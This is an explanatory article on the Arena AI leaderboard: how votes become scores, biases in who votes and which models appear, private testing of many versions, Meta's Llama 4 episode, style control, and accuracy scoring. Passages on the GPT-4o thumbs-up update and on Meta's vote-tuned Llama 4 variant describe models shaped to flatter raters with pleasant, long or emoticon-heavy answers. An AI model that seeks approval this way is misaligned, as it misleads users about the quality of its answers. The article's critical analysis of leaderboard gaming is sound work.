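Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By June, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and a total of 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some of those conversations were with a single model and gave users nothing to vote on.

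Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses the ranking and that Arena's paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that billions of dollars of investment depend partly on the scores.

### From votes to ranks

Arena fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, as developers do when they train reward models, but it gives one score to each chatbot instead of each answer. This allows for the strength of a chatbot's opponents, which a simple win rate would ignore. The scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance that A beats B is:

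P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another would beat it 64% of the time, but leads at the top are much smaller. In the first week of September 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 1507 points, an older Claude model second with 1505, and GLM-5.3 twentieth with 1482. By the rating formula, the leader would beat the second model 50.3% of the time and the twentieth about 54%.

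The leader's margin of error was 5 points, so the order of the first two meant very little. Arena now publishes each model's exact rank along with the range of ranks it could plausibly hold.

### What the votes depend on

Visitors choose the questions as well as the winners. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Arena's users lean towards software developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, which would help a model that is good at Russian even if no model had changed.

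Someone who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the weight of someone who votes once. Arena limits the number of votes from one internet address and trims repeated prompts. About 20% of the prompts that Cohere, an AI company, received from the site were duplicates or near-duplicates.

Some models appear far more often than others. In early 2025, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, as Arena calls its comparisons. The highest daily share for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Arena shows the best models more often so that visitors get better answers.

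If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, appearing less often would make a chatbot's score less precise but would not lower it. But chatbots have different strengths, so it matters which questions and opponents they face. Singh and colleagues simulated four chatbots and two kinds of question, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Retiring one chatbot at that point changed the order of the others, because its old results still counted but it never faced the new questions. On the real site, they found that 205 of 243 public chatbots had almost stopped appearing, though only 47 were officially listed as retired.

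According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site gives less weight to over-represented battles, using a method it improved in July 2025. This reduces the influence of popular models, but it can't show how a retired model would answer today's questions.

The way Arena collects votes can also introduce bias. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

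### Private testing

Companies can enter unreleased models under code names, so they could test many versions and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 code-named models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The researchers identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

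Choosing the best of several versions raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of s. The best of ten scores will be 1.54s too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2s too high. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Their 95% margins of error were around 21 points, which makes s about 11, so the best of 27 copies would have scored about 21 points too high.

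Arena replied that the two scores were within the margin of error. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because picking the highest score exploits that error. Arena's stronger reply is that the error shrinks as votes accumulate. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would raise the score by about 11 points, and that this gain would fall to zero as the released model received new votes.

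Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains based on a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena points out that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose themselves.

New votes remove the effect of luck but not the real differences between versions. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help companies find their best model. But the winning version is the one Arena's voters like best, and a company that tests 27 versions can match their tastes more closely than a company that tests one.

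The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes in the ranking and Arena's business depends on people trusting it.

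### Who gets the data

Every battle gives the developers of both models a real prompt, and sometimes a vote, that they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected to the paper's figure of under 9% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models separately from those released only as trained weights, and the two groups together account for 38.6%.

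To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different amounts of it. They compared the copies with a Llama model on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
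| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that this test used an AI judge and no human votes, so it doesn't show that a model would double its win rate on the site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that Arena data can greatly improve answers to the kind of questions asked on Arena without improving general knowledge. The improvement may still be useful elsewhere, because MMLU's multiple-choice questions can't measure whether a chatbot has become clearer or more helpful.

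The voters' tastes can therefore reach people who have never visited the site. LMArena told its users that their votes had already changed how companies train models and which models they release. This can happen even if a company doesn't train on the votes. If it releases whichever of several finished versions scores highest, all its customers get the one that Arena's voters preferred. A preference for pleasant answers can then reach all of them, as with the thumbs-up data behind the GPT-4o update.

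### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which put it second in the ranking. But the version people could download was different.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

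LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had labelled this one experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta had not said that the score didn't apply to the model it was releasing. LMArena then tightened its policy.

The difference between second and 32nd place roughly measures how far a developer could raise a model's rank by tuning it for the voters. The downloadable version did better on tasks with checkable answers than in the votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, although the two lists included different models.

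### Adjusting for style

The site had been trying to separate style from substance since August 2024, when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control". LMSYS, the group that then ran the ranking, added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γz)

Here r is a model's strength after the adjustment, z measures how much longer or more formatted A's answer is, and γ measures how much voters reward that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. LMSYS also included counts of headings, lists and bold phrases, and estimated all the effects together from the votes.

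Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation would beat an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the time. The adjustment changed many of the ranks, some of which were ties:

| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
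| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Two small models fell sharply after the adjustment, which suggests that much of their appeal came from presentation. LMSYS warned, however, that the analysis can't establish cause. An answer may be longer because the model explained its reasoning, in which case the adjustment would take away credit the model deserved.

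Whether style is an error depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure which answers people like, a clear layout is a legitimate reason to vote for one. Style control estimates which model people would choose if both answers were equally long and formatted the same way. The site now shows these adjusted scores by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. The adjustment covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later developed a similar adjustment for emotional tone, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models had become more expressive.

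### How few votes can change the order

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, that number was two. In both, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Without those two votes, that version moved from second to first.

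This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result also reflects how close the leaders were. Removing just 17 of 109,892 basketball games, chosen by the same method, changed the top team in a rating of the National Basketball Association, but that isn't evidence that the games were badly refereed. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues think the better questions and judges probably explain why that ranking was harder to change, but MT-bench also compared only six models.

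Careless and dishonest votes are a more practical concern. Huang and colleagues cite two studies. In one, replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In the other, adding a few hundred insincere votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. This could also exclude sincere people with unusual tastes, as filtering inconsistent raters could.

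### Agreement with other measures

Arena-Hard, the 500-prompt test that Singh and colleagues used, produces rankings that correlate at 98.6% with the public vote. But its prompts come from Arena, so the correlation shows that an AI judge can predict what voters will like, not that experts would agree with them.

The best recent evidence comes from Arena itself, which added a factual accuracy score in July 2026. AI systems with web access checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles and found about 87% of the claims in ordinary text chats to be true. A model's accuracy was only weakly correlated with its popularity. When accuracy counted for more, the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models generally held steady or rose, while those of Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell. The scores of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily.

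Part of the mismatch comes from how Arena defines accuracy. It averages the truthfulness of an answer's claims, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than an answer with a single true claim, even if the first is far more useful. Still, a voter who doesn't know the subject can't easily spot the false claim. Visitors can now choose a ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%, but it isn't the default.

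Arena also introduced an Expert ranking in November 2025, which uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts and separates the models more clearly. "Expert" describes the prompts, however, and the voters are still whoever wrote them.

Since June 2026, Arena has separately ranked AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or correcting a mistake. One of the ranking's scores originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it. Models could earn credit only after making a mistake, so those that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, including those in which the user had nothing to correct.
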